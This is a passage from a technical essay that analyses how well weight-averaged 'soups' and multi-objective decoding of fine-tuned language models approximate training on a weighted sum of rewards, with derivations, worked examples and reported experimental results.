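
The first parent always gives response 1 and the second always gives response 2. Response 4 maximises the equal-weighted sum. Swapping the rewards of responses 3 and 4 leaves the parents' behaviour unchanged but makes response 3 the best compromise. Any method that works only from the parents, including soups and multi-objective decoding, must give the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Shi and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

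The general theorem covers every penalty whose slope stays finite as the probability of a response goes to zero, including total variation and chi-squared divergence. Under such a penalty, the best policy can give a response zero probability, which doesn't show how low its reward was. The slope of the KL penalty is infinite at zero, so every response keeps some probability, and its reward can be inferred from that probability. The product form is specific to the KL penalty. Other suitable penalties lead to other combinations, such as a weighted harmonic mean.

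For mergers between agents, the theorem means that merging two pure maximisers requires knowing how much each values the options it never takes, which can't be learned by observing what they do. Dai's two AIs have this information because they show each other their utility functions. The theorem no longer applies to trained networks with a small β, but much of the problem remains. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the first parent gives C a probability of 0.7% and B about two in a billion. The product favours the compromise only because those tiny probabilities are right. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on responses it produces itself, so a real network has probably had little or no training on responses this rare.

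Shi and colleagues also bound the damage from imperfect parents. Let L be the largest error in the log-probability that any parent gives to any response, and let C be an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to each parent, real or ideal. Then the product falls short of the optimum by at most

2 · exp(C) · L,

measured in units of KL (multiply by β to get units of reward). The bound is reassuring in form, since small errors cause small losses. In numbers it is loose. An error of 0.01 per token, all in one direction, adds up to L = 2 over an answer of 200 tokens, and with C = 1 the bound is about 11. That allows a very poor policy. The bound also describes the product over whole responses, so the loss from choosing token by token comes on top.

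### Results against soups and joint training

Shi and colleagues tested the method mostly on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023. On Reddit summaries, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness, the front for multi-objective decoding was generally above those for the soup and joint training. For a general assistant, they used rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Decoding beat the soup on all three pairs of rewards, but joint training did best on the pair of harmlessness and humour.

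Conflict does not obviously explain this last result. The harmlessness parent was also fairly funny, and the humour parent fairly harmless, whereas the helpfulness parent scored badly on both. Shi and colleagues offer no explanation. Joint training also did slightly better in their safety experiment, where they trained the parents directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

The best-known figure is decoding's 12.8% gain over the soup, from a weighted score of 0.39 to 0.44, when all three assistant rewards had equal weight. The percentage means little because the reward models' scores have no natural zero. Adding one point to every score would reduce the gain to under 4%. The soup scored higher on helpfulness (0.49 against 0.15), and decoding scored higher on harmlessness and humour.

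Shi and colleagues report results for ten settings of the shares. The last column of the table gives the result of a weighted coin toss between the parent models, calculated from the parents' scores.

| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Multi-objective decoding | Soup | Random parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
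| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.06 |

Decoding led at seven settings. The soup led at the other three, which all gave helpfulness a share of at least 0.4. The headline figure of 12.8% comes from equal weights, where the soup did slightly worse than a randomly chosen parent and decoding did only slightly better than one, so part of that figure reflects a weak soup. Decoding clearly beat a randomly chosen parent at most of the other settings, as the theory predicts if good compromises exist.

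These comparisons measure reward but not KL divergence from the reference model, which is the other half of the objective. Shi and colleagues could not measure that divergence because multi-objective decoding picks one token at each step and so defines no probabilities over responses. They instead printed sample answers to show that the method had not drifted far from the reference model. A method that drifted further could get more reward without being a better solution to the problem in the theorem.

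Two other experiments relax the theory's assumptions. In one, Shi and colleagues stopped training early so that the parent models were far from ideal. The combination still had a better average over five qualities than the soup under all four penalties they tried, but it beat the best single parent under only two.

In the other experiment, they combined a coding model with 7 billion parameters and two models with 13 billion, one trained for safety and one for general quality. These models did not share a reference model, so the identity does not apply directly. With a share of 0.75 for the coding model, the combination scored 45.12 on a coding test, against 41.68 for the coding model alone, and was also better at reasoning and less toxic. With equal shares, it scored 21.95 on coding, lower than any of the three models alone. Models with separate histories can therefore be combined at output,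 which makes this method closer than a soup to a merger of independent agents. But the shares no longer have a clear meaning, so the developer again has to try several.

### Successors

Several methods from 2025 avoid running every parent at once by replacing the parents with something smaller. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reference model unchanged and trains one small value model per reward, which estimates from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. At each step, the system adds up these estimates for each likely next token, weighted by the user's preferences, and raises or lowers the reference model's probabilities accordingly.

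Value models look ahead, but adding their estimates would not close the gap between tokens and whole responses, even if the models were perfect. An ideal parent's next-token probabilities are the reference model's probabilities tilted by that parent's own value estimates, so adding the estimates gives the same rule as multiplying the parents' probabilities. Each estimate treats the rest of the answer as governed by its own reward. In the two-token example, both value models would give the first token "1" a high value, but each value would depend on a different second token.

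Carleton and colleagues nevertheless report a better Pareto front than soups and multi-objective decoding. The rule is the same in theory, so any gain must come from better training or stronger steering. They also compare their method with PARM, which trains a single token-level reward model that takes the preference weights as an input. Its forerunner, GenARM, trains a separate token-level model for each reward and adds their outputs. PARM has usually done better than GenARM, but it must be retrained to add a new reward.

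*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a soup from parents trained on mixtures of the rewards, then steers it with value models. The measure is again hypervolume, but here it is the area between the front and a fixed poor point, so larger is better. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the area was 15.3% larger than for multi-objective decoding, the best of the earlier methods. On helpfulness and humour, it was 28.3% larger than for rewarded soups, which had beaten multi-objective decoding on that pair, contrary to what Shi and colleagues found. The ranking of the two older methods evidently depends on details of the set-up.

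Some of the improvement comes from the new soup rather than from decoding. On helpfulness and harmlessness, steering added only 4.4% to the new soup, so the soup alone was about 10% ahead of multi-objective decoding. On helpfulness and humour, steering added 15.8%. These percentages also depend on the choice of poor point. In a separate check, GPT-4 compared answers directly, and a version of the method that needs less compute again had a better front than the rewarded soup.

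The version that uses less compute averages the weights of the value models instead of running them all. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it lost only 1.9% of the area, so averaging these networks' weights came close to adding up their outputs.

Xie and colleagues also report almost perfect "controllability". The score measures whether, for each pair of preference settings, every reward moves in the same direction as its preference weight. This test is much weaker than the coefficient test. The invented soup for helpfulness and brevity fails the coefficient test but would get a perfect controllability score, because its helpfulness rises and its brevity falls with every step in λ.

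*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) changes the goal from maximising a weighted sum with fixed preference weights to improving whichever reward is lowest at each decoding step.

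## When does averaging weights amount to adding rewards?

Multiplying the probabilities of ideal parents carries out the agreed weighted sum of rewards but requires running every parent, whereas a soup runs only one network. Two arguments connect the soup's averaged weights to a weighted sum of rewards. The first is that if the network's outputs respond to weight changes in a simple enough way, averaging weights has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. The second is that if the rewards depend on the weights in a simple enough way, the best compromise lies on the line between the parents. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, so it matters how quickly the arguments weaken as networks depart from them.

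### Linear outputs

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for every possible next token, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Averaging logits therefore multiplies probabilities. If a token has logits z₁ and z₂ in the two parents, then

exp(λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂) = exp(z₁)^λ₁ · exp(z₂)^λ₂,

and rescaling the right-hand side gives the parents' weighted product, which is the rule that multi-objective decoding applies to each token.

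Now suppose that every logit is linear in the weight changes. A model with task vector τ then has the logit z_ref + g·τ, where z_ref is the reference model's logit and g lists how fast the logit changes with each weight. Because the merging coefficients add up to one, the merged model's logit is

z_ref + g·(λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂.

One network then gives the same probabilities as running both parents and combining them.

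Shi and colleagues point out that this is exact when the parents differ only in a final linear layer, because merging their weights is then the same as combining their logits. A developer could also make it exact by fine-tuning in the tangent space, which means training a linear approximation of the network around the reference model. Task arithmetic, the practice of adding and subtracting task vectors, would then be exact arithmetic on logits. The drawback is that g stays fixed at its value in the reference model, so training can reweight the features that the model already computes but can't build new ones.

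Even with perfect linearity, a soup would only reproduce the token-by-token rule. Like that rule, it could not plan ahead, and it would need the same correction if its parents were trained with different penalties.

### The error from curvature

Real logits are not linear in the weights. The next term in the approximation uses the Hessian H, the table of a logit's second derivatives, which describes how the logit curves as the weights change:

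z(τ) ≈ z_ref + g·τ + ½τᵀHτ.

Let λ be the first parent's coefficient and 1 − λ the second's. Subtract the average of the parents' logits from the merged model's logit. The constant and linear terms cancel, and the quadratic terms collapse into one expression:

error ≈ −½λ(1 − λ)(τ₁ − τ₂)ᵀH(τ₁ − τ₂).

We can check the formula on the tiny network that outputs the product of its two weights. For parents with weights (1, 3) and (3, 1), (τ₁ − τ₂)ᵀH(τ₁ − τ₂) equals −8, so the formula gives an error of +1 at λ = ½. This matches the actual error, since the merged network outputs 4 and the average of the parents' outputs is 3.

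The reference model no longer appears in the formula, so parents can move far from it without causing any error of this order, as long as they move together. The error depends on the distance between the parents, and doubling that distance in the same direction quadruples the error. For fixed parents, the factor λ(1 − λ) peaks at 0.25 at the midpoint and falls to 0.09 for a 90–10 split. Averaged weights therefore differ most from averaged logits in an equal merge, which is probably what two parties of equal standing would ask for.

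The error grows much faster if a developer gives one parent a negative coefficient to push the model away from that parent's behaviour. The factor is eight times as large as at the midpoint with coefficients of 2 and −1, and 24 times as large with 3 and −2. Shi and colleagues tried this with one parent trained for better answers and another trained for safer ones, giving the safer parent the negative coefficient. On one harmful prompt, the soup produced coherent sentences at 2 and −1 but only repeated the word "Start" at 3 and −2. Multi-objective decoding still produced recognisable sentences at 5 and −4. The soup broke down where the formula would lead us to expect it, although this is a single prompt and a second-order formula can't be accurate at such large coefficients.

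### Closeness and connectivity

A shared starting model keeps the parents close together, but longer fine-tuning might drive them apart. Rame and colleagues tested this by doubling the fine-tuning, from two passes through the data to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions, and found that the soups still traced good fronts.

They also adapt an older lemma to this setting. If the parents are close, the merged model's predictions equal the average of the parents' predictions, up to an error proportional to the squared distance between them. The lemma doesn't settle which average the merged model matches, because it applies to both logits and probabilities. Averaging logits gives the product, while averaging probabilities gives the weighted coin toss between the parents. The merged model can't match both exactly, but the lemma allows both because the difference between them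 is of the same order as its error term.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the probabilities that the product and the coin toss give to the compromise C differ by about 0.1 at β = 1, but by only about 0.001 at β = 10, where the parents stay much closer to the reference model. Closeness alone therefore cannot show that a soup does better than taking turns. For that, the logits must stay nearly linear in the weights even though the parents' probabilities differ a great deal. This is possible in a large network, since tiny changes to very many weights can add up to a large change in a logit, but it is a stronger claim than closeness and needs its own evidence.

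Linear mode connectivity is a still weaker condition. It requires merges to score at least the weighted average of their parents' scores, which holds for any reward whose graph is concave (bulges upwards) along the line between the parents' weights. But it only concerns models on that line, so it doesn't show whether a model off the line would be a better compromise.

### Rewards shaped like hills

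The second argument addresses exactly that. Rame and colleagues treat each reward as a smooth hill over the space of possible weights, with the corresponding parent at the top:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖².

The number η_i is the hill's steepness, and in this version it is the same in every direction. To find the best model for preference weights μ, set the slope of the weighted sum to zero. This gives Σμ_iη_i(θ − θ_i) = 0, so the best model is

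θ = Σμ_iη_iθ_i / Σμ_iη_i.

The optimum is a merged model with coefficients proportional to μ_iη_i. The soup therefore contains the optimum for every choice of preference weights and passes the front test. It fails the coefficient test unless the rewards are equally steep. If the second reward is four times as steep as the first, the optimum for equal preference weights is a 20–80 merge.

The formula also accounts for the units of each reward. Multiplying a reward by ten makes its hill ten times as steep, so the correct coefficients shift towards that reward's parent.

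Nobody knows η for a real network, but with two parents a developer can estimate the right coefficient from four scores. Let Δ₁ be the drop in the first reward when the second parent replaces the first, and Δ₂ the drop in the second reward when the first parent replaces the second. If λ is the second parent's coefficient, the merged model's weighted score falls short of giving both parties their maximum by

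μ₁Δ₁λ² + μ₂Δ₂(1 − λ)²,

which is smallest at λ = μ₂Δ₂ / (μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂). The same coefficient appears inside a proof by Rame and colleagues. It holds for any quadratic hills with the parents at the top, even if their steepness varies with direction.

Suppose the parties rescale each reward so that its own parent scores one and the other parent scores zero. Both drops then equal one, and the best coefficient is λ = μ. This rescaling is close to the one that *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* defends. Under these assumptions, the number in the contract can mean what the parties expect if they first agree to rescale their rewards this way.

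### A worked example

When steepness varies with direction, the best compromise can leave the line. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with a model that has only two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The parents sit at the tops of the two hills, and the preference weights are equal.

| Model | Weights (x, y) | First reward | Second reward | Equal-weighted score |
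|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Second parent | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Equal merge | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best merge | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

The four-score rule finds the best merge. The first reward drops by 8 and the second by 20, so the second parent's coefficient should be 20/28, or 5/7.

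The equal merge misses the optimum by 0.9. About 0.64 of that comes from using the wrong coefficient λ, and no coefficient can remove the remaining 0.26. Xie and colleagues present the example as a reason not to train each parent on a single reward, and parents trained on mixtures of the two rewards do merge almost exactly to the optimum. But choosing a better λ removes more than 70% of the loss without any new training.

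The rest is due to the second hill being four times as steep in y as in x. In x, the two rewards are equally steep, so the best position is halfway between the parents. In y, it is four-fifths of the way to the second parent. A merge with a separate coefficient for each weight could reach this point, (2, −0.6). An ordinary merge uses one coefficient for both weights, so it must move too far in x or not far enough in y.

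Rame and colleagues identify the same cause for networks of any size. They suggest using the Fisher matrix to set a coefficient for each weight. This matrix measures how sensitive a model's probabilities are to changes in its weights, and it estimates curvature. The main obstacle is computing it for billions of weights.

### The loss that no coefficient removes

Rame and colleagues also bound this loss. They assume two quadratic rewards whose steepness may differ from weight to weight. For each weight, take the ratio of the steeper reward to the less steep one, and let M be the largest of these ratios. If μ is the second reward's preference weight, the optimum beats the best merge by at most

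μ²(1 − μ)²(MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / {[μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M] · [(1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂]}.

In the example from *Bone Soups*, M is 4 and the bound is about 0.62, compared with an actual loss of 0.26.

With equal preference weights and equal drops Δ, the bound simplifies to ¼ · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))² · Δ. Suppose each parent scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. Each parent's equal-weighted score is then 0.5, and the equal merge's is 0.75. The optimum is at most 0.78 if M is 2, at most 0.92 if M is 10, and never more than 1. So on quadratic hills, the best merge achieves at least half of the possible improvement over a single parent.

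Rame and colleagues cite this bound as one explanation for why soups do worse when the rewards are very different, but the kind of difference matters. Suppose that one reward depends only on one group of weights and the other reward only on another group. The parties have no conflict, and a model that took each group from the right parent would give both of them everything they want. The equal merge moves each group only halfway and scores 0.75. Here M is infinite, and the bound is at its loosest. If instead both rewards have the same steepness for every weight but peak at different points, M is 1 and the soup is optimal, however far apart the parents are.

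The bound therefore doesn't explain why opposed rewards should be a special problem. The other explanation, that the parents are farther apart, explains this better, because neither the linear nor the quadratic approximation holds over large distances. Averaging also loses some of the possible gain when the rewards don't conflict. If each parent had left unchanged the weights that don't affect its own reward, adding both task vectors in full would reach the optimum.

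### Are the parents at the top?

The quadratic argument assumes that training takes each parent to the maximum of its own reward. Rame and colleagues call this reasonable, because a reward with a single maximum is easy to optimise. The helpfulness, harmlessness and humour models of Shi and colleagues allow a rough check. If a reward is quadratic and its own parent maximises it, an equal merge of the three parents should score at least the average of the parents' scores plus one-ninth of the other two parents' combined shortfall from the maximum. The table compares this prediction, calculated from the parents' published scores, with the soup's actual score.

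| Reward | Average of the three parents | Quadratic prediction, at least | Equal soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Harmlessness | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Humour | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The soup scores far below the prediction on every reward. On harmlessness and humour it also scores below the parents' average, which violates the condition that Rame and colleagues call linear mode connectivity. Either the parents had not reached the maximum of their rewards, which is plausible after a short training run with a KL penalty, or the rewards are not quadratic in the weights over distances this large.

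The penalty suggests a different picture, in which the two arguments of this section meet. Suppose that the parents stay close enough to the reference model for each reward to be roughly linear in the weight changes, g_i·τ. (Here g_i is the slope of the reward, not of a logit.) The KL penalty is then roughly quadratic, ½β_i·τᵀFτ, where F is the reference model's Fisher matrix. Each parent maximises

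g_i·τ − ½β_i·τᵀFτ,

which is a hill with the parent at the top, even though the reward by itself is only a slope. All the curvature comes from the penalty. The two hills therefore have the same shape and differ only in steepness, which is proportional to β_i. The best compromise lies on the line between the parents, with coefficients proportional to μ_iβ_i, which is the correction that the product of probabilities requires.

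In this picture, the merged model's rewards are only the weighted averages of the parents' rewards, but its KL divergence is lower than the parents' average. This fits the scores in the table better than the hills do, though not perfectly, and it also fits the WARP experiments, where plain averaging mainly lowered KL. A plot of rewards that leaves out KL can then miss most of what averaging achieves.

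### A counterexample

A general theorem that assumes only ideal parents and a KL penalty cannot replace these approximations. Those conditions are enough for the product of probabilities, but Shi and colleagues prove that they are not enough for soups, by constructing a network in which no merge is optimal.

The example has three possible responses and three rewards, each worth 1 for its own response and 0 for the others. The reference model gives all three responses the same probability, and β = 1. An ideal parent then has a logit of 1 for the response its reward favors and 0 for the other two.

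The network has two layers, and the logit for each response is a weight in the first layer multiplied by a weight in the second. Each parent sets both weights for its own response to 1 and all other weights to 0. Merging the three parents gives weights of λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ in each layer, so the merged logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

Let the preference weights be 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Adding the same number to all logits doesn't change the policy, so the optimal policy needs logits of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t. The merging coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits, which add up to at least 1.39 because t cannot be negative. But merging coefficients must add up to one, so no merge gives the optimal policy.

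This example disproves a general guarantee, but it does not show that soups usually fail or that they fail badly. Even here the shortfall is small. The optimal policy beats the reference model by 0.037 on the objective that includes the penalty. The merge with λ = μ obtains about 87% of that improvement, and the best merge obtains about 88%.

The result also depends on how the network stores the policies. If all three parents had the same first layer, filled with ones, and differed only in the second, they would produce the same outputs as before, but the merged logits would be λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and setting λ = μ would be exactly right. The original version would also work if the coefficients could add up to more than one. Shi and colleagues chose the parents' weights by hand, which is enough for an existence proof, but did not show that fine-tuning from a shared starting model would produce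 them.

However, products of weights are common in real networks. In a low-rank adapter, the change to each layer is the product of two small matrices. A developer who averages each matrix separately across adapters introduces the same kind of distortion, but can avoid it by multiplying each adapter's matrices first and then averaging the products.

The theorem also covers many penalties other than KL. For these it needs only a simple network whose weights are the log-probabilities. Averaging these weights multiplies the parents' probabilities, which is the right combination only for KL.

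### A bound without quadratic hills

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, prove a positive result under weaker assumptions than quadratic rewards. They merge two models that generate traffic situations for testing self-driving software. One reward favours situations that are likely to cause a crash, and the other favours realistic driving. Each parent model trains on both rewards, giving a share *s* of more than one half to its own reward and the rest to the other.

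The theorem assumes that both rewards curve downwards in every direction, at a rate of at least *m* and at most *L*. The optimum then beats the best merge by at most

C · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where C depends on the user's preference weight, on *s*, and on *L* and *m*. Like the error in the logits, the loss shrinks with the square of the distance between the parents.

In a simplified quadratic setting, Nie and colleagues find that merging is exactly optimal for every preference weight between 1 − *s* and *s*. This can't hold for all quadratic rewards, because in the example from *Bone Soups*, parents trained on 60–40 mixtures merge to about (2, −0.58), while the optimum is (2, −0.6). Choosing *s* also involves a trade-off. Parents trained on more balanced mixtures are closer together, so they merge more safely, but they cover a narrower range of preferences.

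The bound applies to the best merging coefficient, so it doesn't justify setting λ = μ. Its main assumption is also false, taken literally. In an attention layer, doubling one matrix and halving its partner leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The reward is flat in that direction, so *m* is zero. The assumption might still hold among the directions that affect the outputs, and that may be enough. But turning the bound into a number for a real network would require estimating *L* and *m* in those directions.

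Nie and colleagues also compare averaging weights with averaging outputs, which here are the predicted paths of vehicles. If the loss is the squared distance from an ideal path, they find that

loss from averaging weights − loss from averaging outputs ≈ ½λ(1 − λ)(D − K),

where D is the average squared difference between the parents' predictions and K is the curvature of the loss along the line between them. Averaging weights is better when K is larger than D. They argue that concave rewards make this likely, and report that the rewards of merged models "closely track or even exceed" the straight line between the parents. But concavity isn't sufficient. If the outputs were linear in the weights, the loss would still curve, D and K would cancel, and the two methods would tie.

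Their direct comparison is better evidence. Averaging weights gave more realistic situations than averaging logits or paths at every level of danger. (The system also generates several candidates and keeps the one with the best score on the user's weighted rewards, so its scores aren't due to merging alone.) In this experiment, the departure from linearity that counts as an error in the argument about logits seems to have improved the merged model.

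## How close do merged models come to models trained on the weighted sum?

In theory, a merge loses more when its parents are far apart and when the rewards curve differently, but the size of the loss in a real network has to be measured by comparing merged models with models trained on the weighted sum. In the first such experiments, in 2023, the models were small and soups usually came close to joint training. Studies from 2025 and 2026 add new training methods, larger models and other kinds of reward. Few of them repeat their training runs, and several compare the merge with something other than a full set of jointly trained models.

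### Keeping the parents close

One remedy for distant parents is to train each of them on all the rewards. In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues train each parent with most of the weight on its own reward and the rest split equally among the others. They tried main weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in runs a fifth of the full length, and kept the one that gave the largest hypervolume.

With mixed parents, setting λ = μ is no longer sensible. Suppose that the helpful parent trains on 60% helpfulness and 40% brevity, and the brief parent on the reverse. If the helpful parent's merging coefficient is λ, the merge as a whole has a helpfulness share of

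0.6λ + 0.4(1 − λ) = 0.4 + 0.2λ.

A developer who set λ = μ could only get shares between 0.4 and 0.6. Xie and colleagues instead set the expression equal to μ and solve for λ, which here gives λ = 5μ − 2. For μ = 0.5, the result is an equal merge. For μ = 0.6, it is the helpful parent alone, which was trained on those weights. For μ = 1, the coefficients are 3 and −2. With more rewards, the parents' shares form the columns of a matrix B, and the rule becomes λ = B⁻¹μ.

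As μ goes from 0 to 1, the ideal compromise traces a curve in weight space. An ordinary soup approximates this curve with a straight line between its ends, while a bone soup uses a line through two points near the middle, at μ = 0.4 and μ = 0.6, extended both ways. If the curve bends gently and evenly, the distance between line and curve is proportional to μ(1 − μ) for the ordinary soup and |(μ − 0.4)(μ − 0.6)| for the bone soup. At μ = 0.5 these are 0.25 and 0.01, and at μ = 1 they are 0 and 0.24. The bone soup is therefore much more accurate in the middle, where a negotiated compromise is likely to be, and less accurate at the ends.

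In the two-weight example from the previous section, the bone soup nearly reaches the optimum at equal preference weights. But for a user who cares only about the first reward, the bone soup scores −0.87 on that reward, while the ordinary soup uses the first parent, which scores 0.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B, with rewards for assistants and for Reddit summaries. They also tested it on T5-large, a much smaller model, which answered questions from given texts. They ran multi-objective decoding only on the LLaMA tasks. The table gives hypervolumes, where larger is better.

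| Model and rewards | Rewarded soup | Multi-objective decoding | Bone soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B: helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-2-7B: helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-2-7B: faithfulness, general preference | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| T5-large: factuality, relevance | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |
| T5-large: completeness, relevance | 0.82 | – | 0.86 |
| T5-large: factuality, completeness | 0.17 | – | 0.20 |

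The bone soup beat the ordinary soup on every pair, by 5% to 25% on five of them and by 84% on the summaries. One other method had an even larger hypervolume on the summaries, 1.23. This method trains a single model that takes the desired rewards in its prompt, but it followed changes in the preferences less reliably and did badly on both assistant pairs.

Some of the gain may come from an extra step rather than from mixing the rewards. After merging, Xie and colleagues push the weights further from the reference model, by an amount they choose on separate data. This step improved the front on helpfulness and harmlessness, and they do not say that they applied it to the other methods.

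The mixed parents were also better trained. When T5-large trained on factuality alone, its KL divergence quickly rose to the limit at which training stops. Parents that gave factuality only a 60% or 80% share trained more steadily and ended up more factual. In these experiments, the bone soup did well even at the ends of the range because the single-reward parents were not the best models for their own rewards. Xie and colleagues' eight randomly chosen mixing matrices also beat the ordinary soup on all three T5 pairs, so training on some mixture seems to matter more than finding the right one.

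Changing the coefficients also mattered. With the same mixed parents but λ = μ, the soup did worse than an ordinary soup on the factuality and completeness pair and only slightly better on the other two pairs. This fits the narrow range of 0.4 to 0.6 in the example.

Only the T5 experiments include jointly trained models for the front test. In the plots, the bone soup came close to the jointly trained models' front for the factuality and relevance pair and went beyond it for the other two pairs. Results were similar across three random seeds. The hypervolumes for joint training are of little use because each front has only two or three points, while each soup has about ten.

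Xie and colleagues also report the μ-weighted reward of the merges for each user's preferences. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it was 2.11 for the bone soup and 1.70 for the ordinary soup. This is closer to a coefficient test because it scores each merge at the weights it is meant for. A full test would also have to search for a better merge at each of those weights.

Bone soup is a somewhat odd model of two agents merging. Up to 40% of each parent model's training already goes toward the other party's reward, so much of the compromise happens before the weights are averaged.

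Merging repeatedly during training also keeps the parent models close together. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, train one copy of the model per reward for *m* steps, average the copies, restart every copy from the average, and repeat. An ordinary soup is the extreme case with a single merge at the end.

The opposite extreme, merging after every step, is joint training. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two rewards, meaning the directions in weight space in which each reward rises fastest. One step of size η takes the copies from θ to θ + ηg₁ and θ + ηg₂. Their μ-weighted average is

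θ + η(μ₁g₁ + μ₂g₂),

which is exactly the step that plain gradient training on the weighted sum would take. So soups and joint training are two ends of one scale, and the interval *m* determines where a method lies on it.

Ghari and colleagues prove a bound on how far the result falls short of the best weighted score, assuming that each reward is a smooth hill with a single top. If *m* isn't too large and every reward takes part in every round, the bound has the form

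(A + B(m − 1)²) / (T + c),

where T is the number of training steps. A grows with the disagreement between the rewards and with the distance from the reference model to the optimum. B grows with the size of the gradients, and c is a constant. For any fixed interval, the shortfall goes to zero as training continues, so frequent merging with λ = μ eventually finds the right compromise. With a single merge at the end, *m* equals T, and the bound grows with the length of training instead. It then guarantees nothing useful.

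Within this range of intervals, the bound is always lowest at *m* = 1, so it gives no reason to merge less often than joint training does. Ghari and colleagues argue for less frequent merging on practical grounds, saying that time spent on a single reward lets a copy learn skills that the combined reward would not teach it. They report better results than both extremes in designing small molecules, generating DNA sequences and summarising text. However, the parties must settle μ in advance, as in joint training.

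### Filling in between trained models

A developer who has trained models on a few different weighted sums may also want models for the weights in between. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether merging can supply them. They used Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained six models on weighted sums of the two, with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They then merged each pair of neighbouring models in equal proportions and compared the results with models trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

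This is easier than merging two specialists, because the parents in each pair differ by only 0.2 in their training weights. The coefficients are chosen by the same logic as in bone soups, since an equal merge of the 0.8 and 1 models has an overall helpfulness share of 0.9.

Two reward models scored the answers to 700 test prompts, one for helpfulness (higher is better) and one for harm (lower is better). The merges differed from the directly trained models by an average of 1.14 points across both scores and every weight except 0.5. Using the nearest of the six trained models instead gave an average difference of 1.69, and using the nearest of only three gave 2.40. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that merging came closest overall but did not reliably reproduce direct training. They point to the weight of 0.9, where the merge did not match the directly trained model's helpfulness.

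The scores themselves give a different impression.

| Weight on helpfulness | Trained at that weight: helpfulness, harm | Merge of its neighbours: helpfulness, harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22, 2.53 | −0.90, −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24, 5.54 | 1.41, 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46, 7.94 | 3.51, 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54, 10.58 | 5.09, 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75, 11.97 | 6.81, 12.42 |

At a helpfulness weight of 0.9, the merge was 2.06 points more helpful than the directly trained model and 0.45 points more harmful, a very good trade for someone who weights helpfulness nine times as heavily as harmlessness. The gap of 1.14 counts improvements as errors. If we instead multiply each score by its weight and subtract harm from helpfulness, the merge scores higher at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.05 lower at 0.5. The units of the two scores are arbitrary, but the merge is better on both at 0.3, and at the other three weights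 where it scores higher, the units would have to be off by a factor of more than ten to reverse the result.

However, merging didn't produce a better compromise than using a mix of the two neighbouring models. Each merge scored within about 0.4 points of the plain average of its two neighbours on both measures, so a developer could have obtained nearly the same averages by picking one of the neighbours at random for each prompt. The merges look good mainly because some of the directly trained models were poor.

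The figures are relevant to the front test, but only over short distances. They can't settle the coefficient test because the evaluation scores have different units from the training objective. With equal weights on the raw scores, for example, the model trained on harmlessness alone would beat every other model in the study. Each model also had only one training run.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, tried to approximate a family of models using only two of its members. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve programming problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests up to a certain input size and 0 otherwise. The loosest reward used only small inputs, on which slow programs can succeed, and the strictest used every test. They did a separate training run for each of six levels of strictness.

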